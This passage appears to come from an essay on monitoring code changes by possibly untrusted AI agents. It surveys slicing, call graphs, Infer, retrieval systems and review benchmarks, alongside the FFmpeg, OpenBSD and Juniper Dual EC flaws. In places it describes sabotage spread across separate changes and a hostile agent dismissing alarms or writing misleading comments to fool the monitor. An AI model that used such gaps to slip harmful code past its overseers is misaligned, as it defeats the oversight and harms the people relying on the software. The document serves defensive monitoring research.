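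Ordinary merge tools compare text. *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* (2018) gives an example in which two variants each add 1 to `x` and the merged program adds 2. This merge meets the criterion many existing tools use.

A more recent definition, from Lira, Borba and colleagues (2025), in *RefFilter*, includes a type of interference that fits the shop well. In "emergent divergence", neither change affects a value alone, but the two together do:

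*V*(base) = *V*(first change) = *V*(second change) ≠ *V*(merged)

The shop will not send invoice 500 to a stranger in the starting version or with either change alone, but it will with both changes. Testing each agent's branch separately would never reveal the problem.

Tools for detecting interference can't yet settle such questions on their own. The 1989 algorithm handles a small language with no function calls, so it couldn't analyse the shop. *A Program Integration Algorithm that Accommodates Semantics-Preserving Transformations* points out that it also raises false alarms when someone rewrites a computation without changing its result. Current tools have the same trouble with refactoring, which means reorganising code while keeping its behaviour. Lira and colleagues' tool drops a warning if all the edits behind it from one side of the merge are refactorings. On 99 merges with known answers,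 this removed nearly 32% of the false alarms without a significant rise in missed conflicts.

The filter's value for security is limited by how accurately it judges whether a refactoring preserves behaviour, including on input that no ordinary user would send.

### A marker in FFmpeg

A refactoring completed a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

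H.264 divides each frame into slices (unrelated to program slices), and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When the decoder smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes uses the neighbouring block, but only if both belong to the same slice. It checks this in a table that records the slice number for every position. Before decoding, it fills the table with 65,535, which means "no slice here". This is the largest number a table entry can hold, but the slice counter can go much higher.

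Real video has a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never gets near 65,535. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, and the last one then has the same number as the marker. For a block at the edge of the frame, the decoder reads the marker where a neighbour would be, treats it as a block in the same slice, and writes outside its memory, which crashes FFmpeg. The attacker controls only a few bytes, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to do more than cause a crash, so they don't rate the flaw as critical.

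They trace the marker to the 2003 commit that introduced the decoder, and say that a refactoring in 2010 turned the bug into a vulnerability, which is why they call it 16 years old. *Detecting a 21-Year-Old FFmpeg Vulnerability Using LLM-Augmented Datalog Analysis* (2026), a write-up of a later detection with a different tool, gives the same two dates, although the age in its title is about two years too low, counting from 2003.

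Anthropic's account doesn't explain what the refactoring changed, so it is unclear how much a reviewer could have seen in the 2010 diff. A reviewer in 2003 could have objected that the marker was also a possible slice number, but there was no known way to exploit that weakness. After 2010, every fuzzer and human reviewer missed the flaw. Randomly generated videos presumably almost never contain a frame with that many slices.

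Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that needed two bugs. The code that handles acknowledgements of network data didn't check where an acknowledged range started, which was normally harmless. Other code could write to an invalid address, but only if the same number was both below one limit and above a higher one. A start position about two billion away from the real data made the arithmetic overflow, so both comparisons came out true. An attacker could then crash the machine remotely. Carlini and colleagues don't say whether the two bugs arrived in separate changes. Either way, a reviewer who looked at only one of them could reasonably have left it unfixed.

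### Juniper's random numbers

In December 2015, the network-equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen routers. The code could let an attacker decrypt traffic on the routers' VPNs (encrypted connections across the internet). *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) found that the attacker had changed one parameter of the random number generator. The change was dangerous because of code that Juniper had released in 2008.

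The generator, Dual EC, uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point on the curve, and *x*(·) takes a point's first coordinate. From a secret state *s*, the generator computes

output = *x*(*sQ*) and next state = *x*(*sP*).

No publicly known method can feasibly recover *s* from *sQ*. But anyone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can multiply *sQ* by *d* to get *sP*, which gives the next state. They can then predict everything the generator produces from then on, including encryption keys. ScreenOS withheld 2 of the output's 32 bytes, which left only 65,536 possibilities to try.

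Juniper said in 2013 that this was not a problem, partly because ScreenOS passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, X9.31. In simplified form, and with the default settings, the code was:

```c
void prng_generate(void) {
    index = 0;
    prng_reseed();
    for (; index <= 31; index += 8)
        x9_31_write_eight_bytes();
}
```

This loop appears to run X9.31 four times, but it never runs because `index` is a global variable that `prng_reseed` leaves at 32. `prng_reseed` also leaves raw Dual EC output where callers expect the finished random numbers.

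Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a revised version of the analysis, list five relevant changes between ScreenOS 6.1 and 6.2. The attack needs the first four:

| Change in version 6.2 | What the attacker would face without it |
|---|---|
| Dual EC supplies the starting values for X9.31 | No Dual EC output to exploit |
| This happens on every call instead of every 10,000 calls | Raw Dual EC output would rarely appear |
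| The loop counter and output buffer become global | X9.31 would run and disguise the output |
| The nonce, a random value sent openly when a connection starts, grows from 20 bytes to 32 | Too few bytes to recover the state, which takes at least 26 |
| The router prepares nonces in advance, usually before the matching secret key | The attacker would have to watch more than one connection |

Most of these changes look harmless alone. The standard allows a 32-byte nonce, and preparing nonces early makes connections faster. In a draft of the 2016 paper, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues reported a test in which Dual EC took roughly 125 times as long as X9.31, so an engineer who added Dual EC would have had an ordinary reason to add the queue as well.

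A reader could find the mistake in the loop, but only by reading both functions and noticing where the code declares `index`. Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in that routine missed it until one of them, Willem Pinckaers, pointed it out. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS also failed to notice that X9.31 never ran. Checkoway and colleagues recommend writing cryptographic code so that a reader can understand each function or module in isolation. A reviewer with little context could then have found this flaw.

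In 2012, someone replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one and updated the expected answer in the generator's self-test to match. The diff would have shown one long, random-looking number replacing another. If X9.31 had worked as Juniper described, the new *Q* would not have allowed this attack. To confirm that the attack worked, the researchers installed their own *Q* on a router they had bought and decrypted its VPN connections, using only the traffic from each connection.

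Before an April 2013 release, an attacker also added a fixed password to ScreenOS that gave administrator access to anyone who knew it. This backdoor did not depend on the 2008 changes, and a careful reader had a much better chance of recognising it from its diff alone.

### What the Juniper evidence leaves open

The researchers believe an attacker inserted the 2012 *Q*, but they could not establish who. The 2008 changes are harder to interpret. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made them, and the draft describes a mixture of deliberate design decisions, accidents and oversights. Nobody outside Juniper knows why the loop counter became global.

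It is also unclear whether the flaw in the 2008 version was only latent. Juniper chose its own *Q* instead of the standard one and has not shown how. If nobody knew the matching *d*, VPN traffic was safe from this attack until 2012, but anyone who knew it could have been decrypting traffic since 2008. Examining *Q* doesn't help, because a maliciously chosen value looks the same as a random one. The New York Times reported in 2013 on documents that strongly implied the US National Security Agency had designed Dual EC to be breakable, but that report concerns the standard and doesn't show what Juniper's engineers knew or intended.

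The answers to these questions might be in Juniper's change history, bug reports and internal emails, but the company has declined to provide more details. Its first repair restored the old *Q* and left the rest of the 2008 design in place. Juniper did not promise to remove Dual EC until after the press had covered the research.

### What to review, and when

A company can review each change alone, the accumulated difference since a version it trusts, or the full codebase before each release.

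| Unit of review | What it can reveal | Cost | Tracing responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change | Harmful edits, and edits with no good explanation | Low for each change | Easy, since each change has an author and a date |
| Accumulated difference | Changes that do harm together, if all of them came after the trusted version | Grows with the time since that version | Possible if the repository keeps the separate changes |
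| Full codebase | Flaws of any age | High for each review | Requires a search through the history |

The Juniper case shows why a full review can't simply replace reviews of individual changes. Reviewing the whole ScreenOS codebase in 2013 could have revealed that X9.31 never ran, but not that *Q* was the wrong number. A reviewer of the 2012 diff could have asked why *Q* had changed, though without knowing that X9.31 wasn't running.

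An accumulated difference helps only if it starts early enough to include the earlier changes. The researchers found all five changes from 2008 by comparing ScreenOS 6.1 with 6.2. A difference that started from a 2011 version would contain the new *Q* and none of the five. Suppose the shop reviews its accumulated changes once a year, and *B* follows *A* by three months. If the timing is random, both fall in the same review 75% of the time, but they never do if the gap is seven years, as in FFmpeg.

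Accumulated differences also get long. If the shop merges 200 pull requests between releases, each adding 158 lines (the median in Kumar's collection), the reviewer has 31,600 added lines to read. The 200 pull requests form 19,900 pairs, so checking every pair is impractical. The reviewer has to look for connections instead, such as a function that one change weakened and another started using. Code that someone added and then removed, as in the TanStack attack, doesn't appear in the accumulated difference.

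Searching a full codebase is now affordable for each release, though perhaps not for each pull request. Anthropic's search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. The security company depthfirst later searched FFmpeg for about $1,000, and its agents found 21 previously unknown flaws. At that price, a search for each of 200 pull requests would cost $200,000. The price of a successful run understates the cost of a search. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. The code searched also has to match the code that ships, which it didn't in the XZ case.

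Once a search finds a flaw, the history can show which changes produced it, as it did for FFmpeg. This doesn't settle who was at fault. An agent whose change completes a flaw that a person left years earlier may have known about the flaw, or may have called a function that looked safe. An investigator would want to know whether the same agent wrote both changes, so the company has to record which agent wrote each change.

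With such records, a company that starts to distrust an agent can review everything the agent wrote. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board had to do this for human contributors after University of Minnesota researchers sent the Linux project deliberately flawed patches. Its re-review covered 435 commits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Grouping changes by author would put *A* and *B* in the same review, however many years apart they were written, but only if the same agent had written both.

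## Methods of giving a monitor the context it needs

Searching the whole codebase for every pull request takes a lot of compute, so a monitor usually has to work from a selection of the code around the diff. A tool can select this code by following data or calls through the program or by ranking passages for relevance, or the monitor can run its own searches.

### Program slicing

Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, showed how to compute a value's slice (the statements that can affect it) automatically, after noticing that experienced programmers already sliced programs mentally while debugging. Suppose part of the online shop looks like this:

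```python
1  number = request.get("number")
2  theme = request.get("theme")
3  user = current_user(request)
4  if user.is_staff:
5      folder = "all"
6  else:
7      folder = user.folder
8  set_colours(theme)
9  send_file(folder, number)
```

A reviewer wants to know what determines `folder` on line 9. Working backwards, the slicer keeps lines 5 and 7 because they set `folder`, and line 4 because it determines which of them runs. Lines 4 and 7 use `user`, so the slicer also keeps line 3, which sets it. Nothing else here affects `folder`, so the slice is lines 3 to 7. The slicer then repeats the process inside `current_user`, and in any function that calls this code, until it finds nothing new.

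A reviewer of a change often needs the opposite, a forward slice, which contains everything a statement can affect. For the change that made `current_user` return a `Guest` object, a forward slice would include `wholesale_prices`.

Slices are often larger than they need to be. If the slicer can't read a function's code, it has to treat the function as reading and changing every outside variable the function can reach. Weiser also proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice. Deciding whether a line belongs in the smallest slice can require determining whether the code before that line ever finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

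Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, tried slicing on real changes at a short-video company with nearly 400 million daily users. They took 45 faults that had cost the company money and traced each to the merge request (another name for a pull request) that introduced it. On average, a request changed 8 C++ files and added 417 lines. The model Llama 3.1 405B then reviewed each request with four different inputs:

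| Input | What the model received | Faults found, all comments | Faults found, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diff | The changed lines | 24% | 11% |
| Parent Function | The smallest function containing the changes | 32% | 11% |
| Left Flow | Code that traces the variables the change assigns | 37% | 20% |
| Full Flow | The same, plus the values the change uses and the signatures of the functions it calls | 39% | 20% |

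The unfiltered figures are averages of three runs. For the last column, Lu and colleagues combined three reviewers' comments and had the model remove any it classified as trivial or wrong.

Slicing helped, but the sample is so small that the gap between 11% and 20% after filtering is four faults. False alarms were also common. With Left Flow, they averaged 94% of the comments on each request before filtering and 75% afterwards. This measure is harsh because it counts every comment that isn't about the recorded fault as a false alarm, even if it is correct.

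A signature gives a function's name, arguments and return type, but not its code. For the invoice diff, Full Flow would show that `get_invoice` takes a number, but not whether it checks who owns the invoice, so the safe shop and the vulnerable one would still look the same.

### Call graphs

A call graph has a point for every function and an arrow from each function to every function it might call. A tool normally builds it by reading the code without running it. A reviewer would follow the arrow forward to `get_invoice` when checking the invoice diff, and follow the arrows from `current_user` backward to its callers when checking the change to that function.

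A static call graph tool can miss a call if the program decides at run time which function to call. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives a Java example in which a program stores the name "Target" in a variable, loads the class with that name, and calls its `hello` method. OPAL, a widely used analysis tool, leaves this call out of its graph because it can resolve a class name only when the name appears as fixed text. It gives no warning, so a reviewer could conclude that nothing calls `hello`.

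Call graphs miss many calls and methods. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, cite earlier studies that compared call graphs with running programs. The median recall for 31 Java programs was 88%. For 39 Python projects, a popular tool found only 49% of the calls made at runtime. On Android, tools missed 61% of the methods that ran. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) attributes some of the Android misses to implicit calls, which the app's code doesn't spell out. The main causes can differ between applications and between tools, so Chakraborty and Olivares (2022), in *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs*, developed a way to measure them for a given set of web applications.

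A call graph that misses a few calls can leave out a large part of a program. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski used the tool Joern to analyse asciinema, a Python program that records terminal sessions. Starting from the program's entry points, Joern's graph reached only 11 of asciinema's 134 functions. But when they ran the program, 113 of the other 123 functions ran. Adding four missing calls to the graph would have connected 50 of those 113. In a second program, Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions that the graph had not reached ran.

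They chose these two programs partly because Joern's graph disagreed with one that people had built by hand, so it may do better on most Python programs. The result is still a reason not to skip code that a graph marks as unreachable. Of the six findings that a security scanner had raised in the two programs, five were in functions that ran even though Joern's graph didn't reach them.

A tool can at least flag where its graph is unreliable. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski wrote a rule that changes a verdict from "unreachable" to "unknown" when the graph around a function looks incomplete. It corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema, but none of the five that concerned security findings. Rafieian and colleagues added warnings to three Java tools at the points where the tools stop trying to resolve a call. On programs not used to develop the warnings, these flagged 74% to 92%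 of the gaps. A monitor that receives such a warning can search for the missing code in another way and look more closely at any diff that adds a call of this kind.

### Function summaries and Infer

Even with a complete call graph, the reviewer may have to read a long chain of functions. A function summary replaces a function's code with a short record of its preconditions and postconditions. Infer, a static analysis tool from Facebook (now Meta), computes such summaries automatically.

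Facebook explains the method with a bug in the Android app of the search engine DuckDuckGo. In simplified form, the app looked up a feed by its identifier and then displayed it:

```java
feedObject = db.selectFeedById(feedId);
feedItemSelected(feedObject);
```

If the database has no matching feed, `selectFeedById` returns null, and `feedItemSelected` then crashes when it asks the missing object for its web address. Infer's summaries, again simplified, contain what it needs to find the bug:

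| Method | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| `selectFeedById` | The database object exists | Returns null, or returns a valid feed object |
| `feedItemSelected` | `feedObject` is valid and not null | Not needed to find this bug |

Infer first summarises each method without looking at its callers. In `selectFeedById`, it finds that the search can come back empty, so it records two possible results, a valid object or null. In `feedItemSelected`, it finds that null would cause a crash, so it records a valid object as a precondition. When it reaches the two lines above, it checks both results against the precondition. Null fails, so Infer reports a bug. It doesn't have to read either method again, and it can use the same summaries for every other caller.

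This also works for long chains of calls. In 2014 Facebook reported 15 bugs that Infer had found in OpenSSL, and an OpenSSL developer fixed them. In one, `X509_gmtime_adj` could return a null from a function several calls further down to code that didn't handle it. Infer's full explanation had 61 steps and passed through eight procedures in six files. The Clang Static Analyzer, which as far as Facebook knew examined one file at a time, didn't find the bug.

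Facebook's engineers spent hours on this report and still weren't sure the error could happen. Infer had shown that its summaries allowed a null result, but not that any real run of the program would produce one. A report like this may still be useful in a security monitor, because it identifies the condition for a person to check.

Infer took about 22 minutes to analyse OpenSSL's 300,000 lines on one processor, after five minutes of preparation. When engineers fixed a bug by editing one file and ran Infer again, it took 41 seconds because it processed only that file.

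A change like the one to `current_user` would be harder to check that quickly. Comparing the function's summaries before and after the edit would reveal the new return value. But to find the vulnerability in `prices.py`, a tool would have to reanalyse the function's callers, and then the callers of any whose summaries also changed. The 41-second test used a change that added a null check, so it doesn't show how long this reanalysis would take.

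A summary also contains only the kinds of fact that its designers chose. Infer can detect that null is dangerous because a crash is a bug in any program. But no general rule requires `get_invoice` to check who owns an invoice, so a company would have to write that rule down or have a language model infer it from other code.

### Facebook's experience with review-time analysis

Facebook first ran Infer every night on its entire Android codebase. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the reports to developers, who acted on almost none of them, even though the team thought fewer than 20% were false alarms. When the team had Infer comment on changes during code review instead, developers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported. The analysis was the same, but developers now got the reports while they were still thinking about the code they had just written.

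By 2019, Facebook was using a tool called Zoncolan to follow untrusted data through more than 100 million lines of website code. A full analysis took less than 30 minutes. In one six-month period, Zoncolan stopped 211 severe security and privacy problems during review and found another 122 in code that was already merged. Only about a third of its checks ran during review, because Facebook tested each check on the full codebase and reduced its false alarms before using it there.

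The 70% fix rate is good evidence for catching honest mistakes at review time, but weaker evidence about sabotage. A hostile agent might ignore the alarm or explain it away, so someone other than the author has to investigate it, and that person doesn't already have the code in mind.

### Ranked retrieval and CPRVul

A language model can also write summaries and judge which ones matter. In February 2026, Li and colleagues, who used the MariaDB flaw as their motivating case, presented a system called CPRVul that does this for C and C++ functions. It works in four steps:

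1. It downloads the repository and extracts every function that calls the target, every function that the target calls, and every global variable that the target uses.
2. GPT-4.1 writes a short security profile of each item. For a caller, the profile says where the data comes from and whether anything has checked it.
3. GPT-4.1 scores each item for its relevance to the target, and the system keeps the highest-scoring ones that fit in the detection model's input.
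4. A second model, which Li and colleagues trained on written explanations of why functions are vulnerable or safe, reads the target and the selected items and gives a verdict.

GPT-4.1 had the fixes and the public vulnerability descriptions when it wrote the training explanations, but the detection model has neither when it examines a new function.

Li and colleagues first gave two small models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, the target function followed by the raw code of its context, without any selection. Adding this context lowered UniXcoder's accuracy from 56.65% to 54.22% on PrimeVul, a collection with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy also fell in the other five comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points.

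In this test, the function and its context together had to fit into 1,024 tokens, the most that UniXcoder can read. A function of 900 tokens would leave room for only 124 tokens of context, perhaps a dozen lines. The test therefore shows that small models made poor use of whatever raw context fitted, not that extra code generally harms reviewers. Current models can read far more and are much better at reasoning about code, so they may not have the same problem.

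The full CPRVul system reached 67.78% accuracy on PrimeVul, but it used a 32-billion-parameter model instead of UniXcoder. Removing the profiling and selection steps lowered its accuracy by 2.36 points, while removing the reasoning step lowered it by 15.24, so the choice of context can't explain most of the improvement over UniXcoder. UniXcoder itself did slightly worse with the selected profiles than with the function alone.

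The selection steps also lowered recall, from 75% to 68%. Accuracy rose because the false-positive rate fell by more, from about 44% to 33%, as calculated from the published precision and recall. Since both rates changed, these figures don't show whether selection would raise recall at a fixed false-positive rate. A false-positive rate of 33% is far too high for everyday use. If CPRVul had the same error rates on 1,000 changes of which 10 were harmful, it would catch about 7 and raise more than 300 false alarms.

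CPRVul considers only direct callers and called functions. The null value in OpenSSL came from a function much further away, which would not have been among the candidates. CPRVul's profile of `X509_gmtime_adj` might have mentioned the null, but only if GPT-4.1 had recalled or inferred what happens further down the call chain.

*CTX-Coder* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) converts related functions into numerical representations that a model can use while it reads the target. This helped the model handle long inputs, although its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.84 on code of under 150 lines to 0.59 on code of over 300. To save time on projects larger than 100 megabytes, Wang and colleagues built the call graph only from the target's directory and its two parent directories. In a project like Linux, this limit could exclude a function elsewhere in the kernel that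 determines whether the target is vulnerable.

### Searching the repository and running the code

An agent that searches the repository can choose its own context as it works. It reads the diff, searches for a name, opens a file and decides what to look for next. Text search can find connections that a call graph misses, such as a configuration file's reference to a function. Judging by Snyk's benchmark, strong models seem to be good at this step-by-step searching.

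The monitoring agent can also search for the wrong thing. A search for `hello` in the Java example would find the method, but if a program assembles the name from pieces, a search for the full name won't find the call. The untrusted agent may also have written some of the comments and documentation that the monitor reads, so the monitor has to check what the code does instead of relying on them.

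If the monitor can run the program, it can answer some questions by testing, such as whether one customer can fetch another's invoice. It can also record which functions run and add calls that were missing from the call graph.

Running a program can show that a function is reachable but not that it is unreachable, because a function that doesn't run may need a different input. The asciinema project's own test script ran 86 of the 123 supposedly unreachable functions. Extra tests brought the total to 113, and Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski wrote some of these tests specifically to reach known findings. Three of the five functions with security findings ran only in the extra tests. For Sublist3r, the test environment had no network connection, so code that handles successful search results never ran.

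Some kinds of context cause trouble for several of these methods at once:

| What decides whether the change is safe | Why a monitor may not receive it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| A call chosen at run time | The call may not contain the function's name | Recording calls while the program runs |
| Code in another language | Many slicers and call graphs cover one language, such as C++ in the work by Lu and colleagues | Searching for shared names, such as web addresses and database columns |
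| Generated code | The build creates files that aren't in the repository | Building the project before searching it |
| Settings outside the repository | No file available to the monitor contains them | Stating the condition and having someone with access check it |

Some generated code is hard to search even after a build. Java programs, for example, can create classes while they run. Rafieian and colleagues excluded calls to such classes from their study, so their figures for how well the warnings work don't cover those calls.

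### Choosing a file before knowing the flaw

A retrieval method has to select files before the reviewer knows what is wrong. Sometimes the diff is enough to show where to look. If it changes what a function returns, the function's callers are worth reading, and so are any functions the diff calls. But when a new administrative page lacks `require_staff`, the useful evidence is in the other eleven administrative pages. The new page may neither call those pages nor share data with them, so a method that follows calls or data may miss them.

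Reading all the nearby code soon becomes impractical. The repositories Li and colleagues processed contained about eight called functions per target. If every function called eight new ones, there would be 584 functions within three steps of the target. Summaries avoid this problem for facts like "may return null", because each summary passes the fact on to the next, but they don't help with facts that nobody thought to record.

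The best kind of context may also depend on the kind of fault. After filtering, Llama 3.1 found 8 of the 31 security faults in the video company's sample with Left Flow and 1 with the parent function. Of the 12 logic faults, it found 1 with Left Flow and 4 with the parent function. These numbers are small, but they suggest that choosing one kind of context means partly guessing what kind of fault to expect. Lu and colleagues suggest combining several kinds, since with almost every input the model found some faults that it missed with the others.

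A monitor could also work out what to check first and then retrieve the relevant code. It could run a search for each developer assumption that Liu and Böhme's method produces. For the invoice diff, the assumption "`get_invoice` checks the owner" names the function to retrieve. Such searches might also have removed many of the method's false findings, since surrounding code already handled most of the dangers those findings described. Searching wouldn't help with an assumption that the model never produces, and a line as ordinary as the one in MariaDB has little in it to prompt one.

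Retrieval gets harder when a flaw depends on several pieces of code. Let *r* be the chance that the monitor receives any one of the *k* pieces it needs for a verdict. If it receives each piece independently, it gets all of them with probability *r*ᵏ, and the share of harmful changes that it can't tell from harmless ones falls from *q* to *q*(1 − *r*ᵏ). With the earlier illustrative values (*q* = 0.4, *t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.02) and *r* at 80%, the limit on recall rises from 55% to 83% if the monitor needs one piece, but only to 73% if it needs three.

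This calculation assumes that *t* is unchanged and the monitor still reads the code just as well, but the UniXcoder test suggests that extra material can make a weak model's judgement worse. For each missed flaw, testers can record whether the deciding code was in the monitor's input, which shows whether retrieval failed or the monitor had the code and didn't recognise the problem.

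## Experiments on how much context helps

Two recent experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether a model reviews code better when it sees more than the diff. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code. In March 2026, Kumar reported that eight models all reviewed worse when their input contained more context.

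### Eight models that scored lower with more context

Kumar collected 350 pull requests from 65 open-source projects, along with the comments human reviewers had written on them. Kumar then tested eight models on 100 of these pull requests: Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3, two Mistral models (Large 3 and Small), two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6), and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model reviewed every pull request with three different inputs. The smallest contained the diff and a short summary of the change, the middle one added some surrounding code, and the largest added outlines of the tests as well.

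The instructions called for about four to six problems per pull request. Another model, GPT-5.2, compared the answers with the human comments. It marked an answer as confirmed if a human had raised the same problem, plausible if the point was correct but no human had made it, and fabricated if it was wrong or referred to code that wasn't in the input.

With the smallest input, the models found between 21% (GPT-4o-mini) and 31% (DeepSeek V3) of the problems that the human reviewers had raised. Kumar suggests, based on earlier research, that a second human reviewer might find 50% to 70% of them.

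Kumar compared the three inputs using an overall score that rises with recall and precision and falls when a model invents problems or repeats itself. All eight models scored lower with the fullest input than with the smallest. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 to 0.122, and GPT-4o from 0.134 to 0.090. Both Mistral models scored slightly higher with the fullest input than with the middle one, although Kumar describes a steady decline.

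The paper also groups the pull requests by where the evidence for a problem lies. Each cell below gives the scores for the smallest, middle and fullest inputs, in that order:

| Where the evidence lies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the changed lines | 0.18, 0.19, 0.14 | 0.21, 0.19, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.13, 0.15 |
| In unchanged code in the same file | 0.22, 0.10, 0.09 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.08, 0.06 |
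| In files that depend on the changed ones | 0.17, 0.13, 0.14 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 |

Sonnet 4.6's and DeepSeek V3's scores on problems that depend on unchanged code in the same file fell by half or more when the models were also shown the surrounding code, even though it should have helped most with these problems. Kumar attributes the drop to the models losing track of the changed lines when the same text also contains unchanged code.

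The categories are less reliable than their names suggest, because they depend on whether reviewers attached their comments to changed lines. A reviewer who noticed that `get_invoice` doesn't check ownership would probably comment on the new line that calls it. The problem would then count as visible in the changed lines, even though the evidence is in another file. With the smallest input, Sonnet 4.6 also scored higher on problems that supposedly needed other code (0.22) than on those that didn't (0.18).

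A bigger limitation is that the models received little context. Even the fullest input was a fixed text of about 2,500 tokens, with only 100 to 300 for related files, or perhaps 10 to 30 lines of code. The inputs also included changes from at most four files, while the median pull request in the collection touches six, so the models often didn't see the whole change.

Kumar reports detection rates only for the smallest input, so the lower scores with more context could come from missed problems, false alarms or both. Only one of the 350 pull requests is a security fix, so the results mostly concern ordinary code quality. The text gives the three categories shares of 34%, 40% and 26%, but the tables give 66%, 21% and 12%. The tested sample matches neither, with 40, 40 and 20 pull requests.

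The experiment is reasonable evidence that a few hundred tokens of preselected code didn't help these models. It doesn't show what would happen if the models could search for context themselves.

### OpenAI's reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues describe a comparison in which people judged comments that OpenAI's models had made on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With a default prompt and only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and a way to run code, it found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for code review, did better still and made fewer wrong or unimportant comments.

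GPT-5 gained two abilities at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Running code may account for much of it, because a reviewer that suspects a bug can write a test and drop the suspicion if the test passes. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product.

OpenAI also measured how GPT-5.1-Codex's recall depends on how much it reasons, using changes from OpenAI's own codebase that contained known problems. Beyond a small reasoning budget, more reasoning mostly reduced false alarms. Recall was consistently higher on code written by people than on code written by Codex, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. A company that limits its monitor's reasoning to save money may therefore lose the most recall on code written by AI, which is the code it most wants to monitor.

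OpenAI has also published figures from everyday use. Its reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud version writes on its own. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Over 80% of users' reactions to the reviewer's comments are positive.

These figures measure how useful the comments are and reveal little about recall, since a reviewer that commented only on obvious bugs could do well on all of them. OpenAI chose to accept somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues contrast this with the automated checks OpenAI uses while training coding models, which are meant to catch as much as possible even if they are oversensitive. A monitor for sabotage is more like those checks than like a review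 tool for developers.

### Supplied context and context the model looks up

Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, compared supplied context with context that the model finds for itself. Their collection, JITVul, has 879 known vulnerabilities from PrimeVul. Each comes as a pair of functions, one vulnerable and the other repaired. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judged every function under three conditions:

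1. The model saw only the function.
2. The model also saw up to five callers and called functions, which a program had chosen because their text resembled the function's.
3. The model worked as an agent that could ask for a function's callers, the functions it calls, or the code of any of these.

A model got credit for a pair only if it called the vulnerable version vulnerable and the repaired version safe. The table shows the share of pairs that each model got right:

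| Model and prompt | Function alone | Supplied functions | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 1.0% | 1.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o, told to work step by step | 15.0% | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, basic prompt | 3.4% | 2.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to work step by step | 3.4% | 4.9% | 16.8% |

With the basic prompt, supplying functions didn't help either model, but letting the model look functions up helped a lot. However, an agent has to reason before each lookup, and for GPT-4o the reasoning may have mattered more than the lookups. When GPT-4o saw only the function, telling it to work step by step raised its result from 1% to 15%. With the same instruction, the agent's lead over supplied functions shrank to half a percentage point. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from the instruction alone, and its agent kept a 12-point lead.

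None of the methods was reliable. Guessing at random on each version would get 25% of pairs right, and the best result with any prompt was 20.2%. The models tended to give both versions the same answer, so this doesn't quite mean that they were worse than guessing. With or without supplied functions, they called both versions vulnerable in roughly 40% to 95% of pairs. The agents did this in about 35% to 50%.

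The usual F1 score would not have shown this problem, because models that called nearly everything vulnerable got high recall with about 50% precision, and so often scored higher than the agents. The agents were also inconsistent in how much they looked up. With the basic prompt, the GPT-4o-mini agent averaged 5.85 lookups for a vulnerable function and 1.79 for a repaired one.

The agents could follow calls but couldn't search for text or run anything, and the models date from 2024. The collection also leaves out flaws whose repairs change several functions, and searching might matter more for those flaws.

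### Descriptions of a change and the code around it

Context also includes the reason for a change. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared written explanations with surrounding code. The explanations were the issue, which describes the bug or request behind a change, and the pull request's own description. The surrounding code was the function or class around the change, before and after the edit. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four open-weight coding models on 1,080 examples from 90 popular projects.

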